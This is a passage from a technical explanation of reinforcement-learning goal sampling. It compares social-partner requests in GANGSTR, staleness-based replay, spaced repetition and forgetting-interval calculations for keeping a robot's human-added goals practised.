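In GANGSTR, the arm rehearses proposed arrangements that it failed to build. If it builds one at the first attempt, it doesn't store the proposal for rehearsal, and the arrangement becomes one of many it can practice. The partner also stops proposing an arrangement as a new goal once the arm has discovered it. This suits a partner that wants the arm to learn as many arrangements as possible, but it would give no priority to one particular tower that a person cared about.

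Agents do return to mastered goals when those goals are steps toward harder ones. Each time an agent rehearses a five-block tower by starting from a four-block tower, it also gets practice on the smaller one. Returning to mastered goals can matter for later learning. In the thesis, agents that explored from goals with high learning progress mastered three-block towers and then turned to other goals, so they rarely went on from there to taller towers.

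*Help Me Explore* explains how a pair enters the store but gives no rule for removing one. If pairs are never removed, the robot keeps rehearsing goals it has mastered, which could protect those skills. However, each pair's share of rehearsal shrinks as the store grows. If the robot rehearsed in half of its episodes, each pair would get 1,250 episodes per block with four pairs in the store, but only about 12 with 400.

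A permanent store would also keep the robot practising an impossible goal. Akakzia and colleagues avoided this problem by building the partner's map from arrangements that can be reached by moving one block at a time, but the robot has no such map. If one of four stored pairs were for the box on the unreachable shelf, the robot would practise it for 1,250 episodes per block, ten times as many as under the 5 per cent reserve.

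### An agent that asks for help

The thesis also describes a later version of GANGSTR that decides for itself when to ask the partner for a goal. It measures absolute learning progress much as *MAGELLAN* does, by comparing a network's current predictions of success with earlier ones. The probability of asking for help is

exp(−β × average learning progress),

where the average covers the whole pool. If β is 50 and average progress is 0.02, the agent asks in about 37 per cent of episodes. If progress stops altogether, it always asks. A larger β makes it ask less often for the same amount of progress.

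The table gives results from five training runs per setting.

| Setting | Social episodes | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0% | 75% |
| β = 200 | 0.001% | 72% |
| β = 100 | 0.5% | 87% |
| β = 50 | 7% | 93% |
| β = 20 | 52% | 92% |
| Partner chooses every goal | 100% | 81% |

The last row is not a clean comparison with the middle rows, because its partner drew on 12,666 arrangements and theirs had only 321.

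In this version, the agent puts failed proposals in the same pool as the arrangements it has reached, instead of reserving half of its practice for them as in the earlier paper. With β = 50, the agents found roughly 2,500 of the 12,666 arrangements. If they chose evenly from a pool of that size, each failed proposal would get about 4 of every 10,000 self-chosen episodes. This may partly explain why the agents needed more help than in the earlier paper, although the two versions also differ in other ways.

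Because the rule averages progress over the whole pool, it protects a few human-added goals poorly. Suppose the robot is making no progress on any of its 200 goals, so with β = 50 it always asks for help. If its success with the cup then falls from 95 to 60 per cent, the fall counts as progress. The average rises to 0.00175, so forgetting the cup lowers the probability of asking from 100 to 92 per cent. A separate average for the four human-added goals would not fix this, because a fall would still count as progress. The robot would also need a required level of competence, as with any sampler based on absolute progress.

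### Returning by time since last practice

A sampler can also bring goals back without help from a partner. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, describe a method for agents that train on many levels of a game. It scores each level by the size of the agent's errors in predicting reward, because large errors suggest that the agent can still learn something there. It also records when the agent last played each level. The probability of replaying level i is

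(1 − w) × S_i + w × (t − t_i) / Σ(t − t_j),

where S_i is the level's share based on its score, t is the current episode, t_i is the episode in which the agent last played the level, and the sum covers all the levels played so far. The second term is the staleness term, and w is its weight. The longer the agent leaves a level alone, the more likely it is to return.

Its purpose is to keep the scores up to date, which would also help the robot with its old record on the cup.

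Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 16 games, with ten training runs per game. With w = 0.1, average performance on unseen levels was 28 per cent higher than with even sampling. Performance improved only when the sampler used both scores and staleness. However, a sampler based on recent changes in reward, which is closer to learning progress, worked best without staleness. These tests measured performance on new levels, so they do not show whether staleness preserves a particular skill. The rule is still in use, for example in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026).

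The main advantage of a staleness term over the exploration floor is that the longest gaps between practices of a goal are shorter. Suppose the robot replaced its floor with a staleness term of the same weight, 0.2, and all 200 goals depended on that term for practice. The robot would still practise each goal once every 1,000 episodes on average, but the chance of a gap longer than 3,000 episodes would be less than 0.1 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent under the floor.

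The staleness rule does not prevent crowding, because the average gap between a goal's returns grows with the pool. If 100,200 goals all depended on the rule, each would return only about once every 500,000 episodes. The robot could avoid this by applying the rule only to the human-added goals, within their reserved share.

### Does spaced repetition help?

People often remember more when they review material at increasing intervals. Speckmann and Eimer tested whether this also works for reinforcement learning, using 15 grid-world tasks and ten training runs per method. They adapted two systems that people use for study:

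- Leitner moves a task through five stages. Each success moves it up a stage, and a failure sends it back to the first.
- SuperMemo also considers how well the agent did, and brings back poorly performed tasks sooner than well-performed ones.

They used these systems to set the probability of choosing each task, then compared them with Prioritized Level Replay and random choice. Spacing gave no overall benefit. Prioritized Level Replay had the highest average at the end of training and the most consistent results, although the ranges for all four methods overlapped. Performance also fell further from its peak by the end of training under both spacing systems than under Prioritized Level Replay, even though spacing should prevent this kind of loss.

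The best method varied by task. SuperMemo did much better than Prioritized Level Replay on going to a door and on using a key to get through one. Random choice was best on unlocking a door and on crossing a room with obstacles, the task agents had repeatedly forgotten in the earlier experiment. Speckmann and Eimer suggest that the spacing systems failed to account for how tasks affect each other. If practising one task also preserves another, a separate schedule for each can waste time on the second.

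Spacing also does little to separate hard goals from impossible ones. Under the Leitner system, the box goal would never leave the first stage, and the jar goal would nearly always be there too.

The experiment does not show whether spacing would help a few protected goals. It measured average performance over all 15 tasks, none of which had priority. It also tested two ready-made systems, so another set of intervals might work better.

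### How long can the robot leave a mastered goal?

To choose an interval, the robot needs an estimate of how fast it forgets. Suppose that its success with the cup falls exponentially when it stops practising, halving every h episodes. This is an assumption, because no known study has measured such a curve for a human-added goal. The time until success falls from a starting level to the lowest acceptable level is then

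interval = h × log₂(starting level / lowest acceptable level).

With a half-life of 50,000 episodes, a fall from 95 to 85 per cent takes

50,000 × log₂(0.95/0.85) ≈ 8,000 episodes.

If 20 episodes of practice restore the skill, the cup goal needs 20 episodes in every 8,000, or 0.25 per cent of practice. The four human-added goals together would need 1 per cent if the robot had mastered them all and forgot them at the same rate. The exploration floor gives each goal only 0.1 per cent, while the 5 per cent reserve gives each 1.25 per cent.

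The answer depends heavily on the half-life. The last column of the table shows what happens if the true half-life differs from 50,000 but the robot still returns every 8,000 episodes, assuming each return fully restores the skill.

| Half-life | Interval for a fall from 95% to 85% | Practice needed per goal | Success just before each return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 episodes | 1,600 episodes | 1.25% | 55% |
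| 25,000 episodes | 4,000 episodes | 0.5% | 76% |
| 50,000 episodes | 8,000 episodes | 0.25% | 85% |
| 250,000 episodes | 40,000 episodes | 0.05% | 93% |

The robot could estimate the half-life from its own results, but one set of 20 tests is not enough. If the true half-life is 50,000 episodes, the robot should succeed in about 17 of 20 tests after a gap of 8,000 episodes. By chance it might succeed in 15, which would give an estimate of about 23,000, or in 18, which would give about 100,000. There is also an 18 per cent chance that it succeeds in 19 or 20, which would suggest no forgetting.

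It is therefore safer to start with short intervals and lengthen them only after several good results. If the robot doubled the interval from 8,000 to 16,000 episodes too soon, its success rate would fall to 76 per cent before the human goals were next re-injected. The alarm rule described earlier, which triggers at 15 or fewer successes in 20, would miss that drop almost half the time.

The half-life may also change during training. In most of Speckmann and Eimer's runs, agents took longer to forget a task after relearning it several times. New self-generated goals could shorten the half-life if practising them interfered with the cup skill. The 20 episodes assumed for restoring the skill are also uncertain. Agents in the Minecraft experiment by Kanitscheider and colleagues recovered old skills quickly, but a skill that has fallen to 55 per cent will probably need more practice than one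 at 85 per cent.

### Fixed, triggered and requested returns

The robot could return to a goal on a fixed schedule, after a failed test, or when a person asks. The table compares how much practice each option takes for four mastered goals over a million episodes, using the 50,000-episode half-life and 20 episodes per return.

| What starts a return | Practice used | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
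| Every 8,000 episodes | 10,000 episodes | Choose the interval and revise it if skills slip |
| A failed test of five attempts, run every 8,000 episodes | 2,500 test attempts, plus 20 episodes per return | Supply a reliable test and set the pass level |
| A request | 20 episodes per request | Notice each loss and ask, about 500 times to match the fixed schedule |

A test saves practice only if it takes far fewer episodes than the return it might avoid. Suppose the robot makes five attempts with the cup and practises 20 more times if any of them fails. At 95 per cent success, the test triggers a return 23 per cent of the time, so the robot averages about 9.5 episodes instead of 20. At 85 per cent, the test triggers a return 56 per cent of the time and the average rises to 16. That saves little practice, and the test would miss the loss nearly half the time.

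Tests are more useful when a skill takes many episodes to restore. If restoring the cup skill took 500 episodes, re-injecting the goal every 8,000 episodes would use more than 6 per cent of all practice. Testing the skill with 20 attempts at the same interval would use only 0.25 per cent, and the goal could then be re-injected only when the robot needed the practice.

Akakzia's thesis makes one direct comparison between agents that asked for help when progress was low and agents that got help at a fixed rate. For the agents that asked, about 7 per cent of episodes were social and success reached 93 per cent. For the fixed-rate agents, between 6.5 and 9.5 per cent of episodes were social and success was 91 to 92 per cent. These differences in success are within the variation between training runs.

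Akakzia favours having agents ask for help, partly because agents that asked built five-block towers an average of 106 times, compared with 71 for the fixed-rate agents that received the most similar amount of help. But the agents with 9.5 per cent social episodes built them 138 times, and the counts varied widely. The experiment tested when to introduce new goals, so it does not show whether bringing back an old goal on a trigger refreshes a skill better than bringing it back at fixed intervals.

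Bringing goals back at random, as in Nemotron-Cascade, requires no schedule or test, but a goal can by chance go unpractised for a very long time.

Requests take the most human effort. Training in the thesis lasted about 250,000 episodes, so 7 per cent of them would be about 17,500 social episodes. If each took a person ten seconds, the total would be nearly 49 hours, and even 0.5 per cent would take about three and a half hours. The simulated partner also knew everything the agent had discovered and described each goal with 35 yes-or-no values. Akakzia suggests real partners could use partial descriptions or ordinary language instead.

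A person may also notice a loss late. If the robot's success with the cup has fallen to 85 per cent, someone who asks for the cup from time to time will, on average, see the first failure on about the seventh request. That request then has to lead to practice. Thomaz and Breazeal (2007) let Leo treat a request as a suggestion, but for the robot to return to the goal reliably, it should reserve the 20 episodes as soon as the person asks.

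A fixed schedule can handle most re-injections of a goal the robot has already mastered. Requests from a person are more valuable when that person knows something the schedule doesn't account for, such as that someone has moved the shelf, or that the robot should learn to loosen the lid before trying to open the jar.
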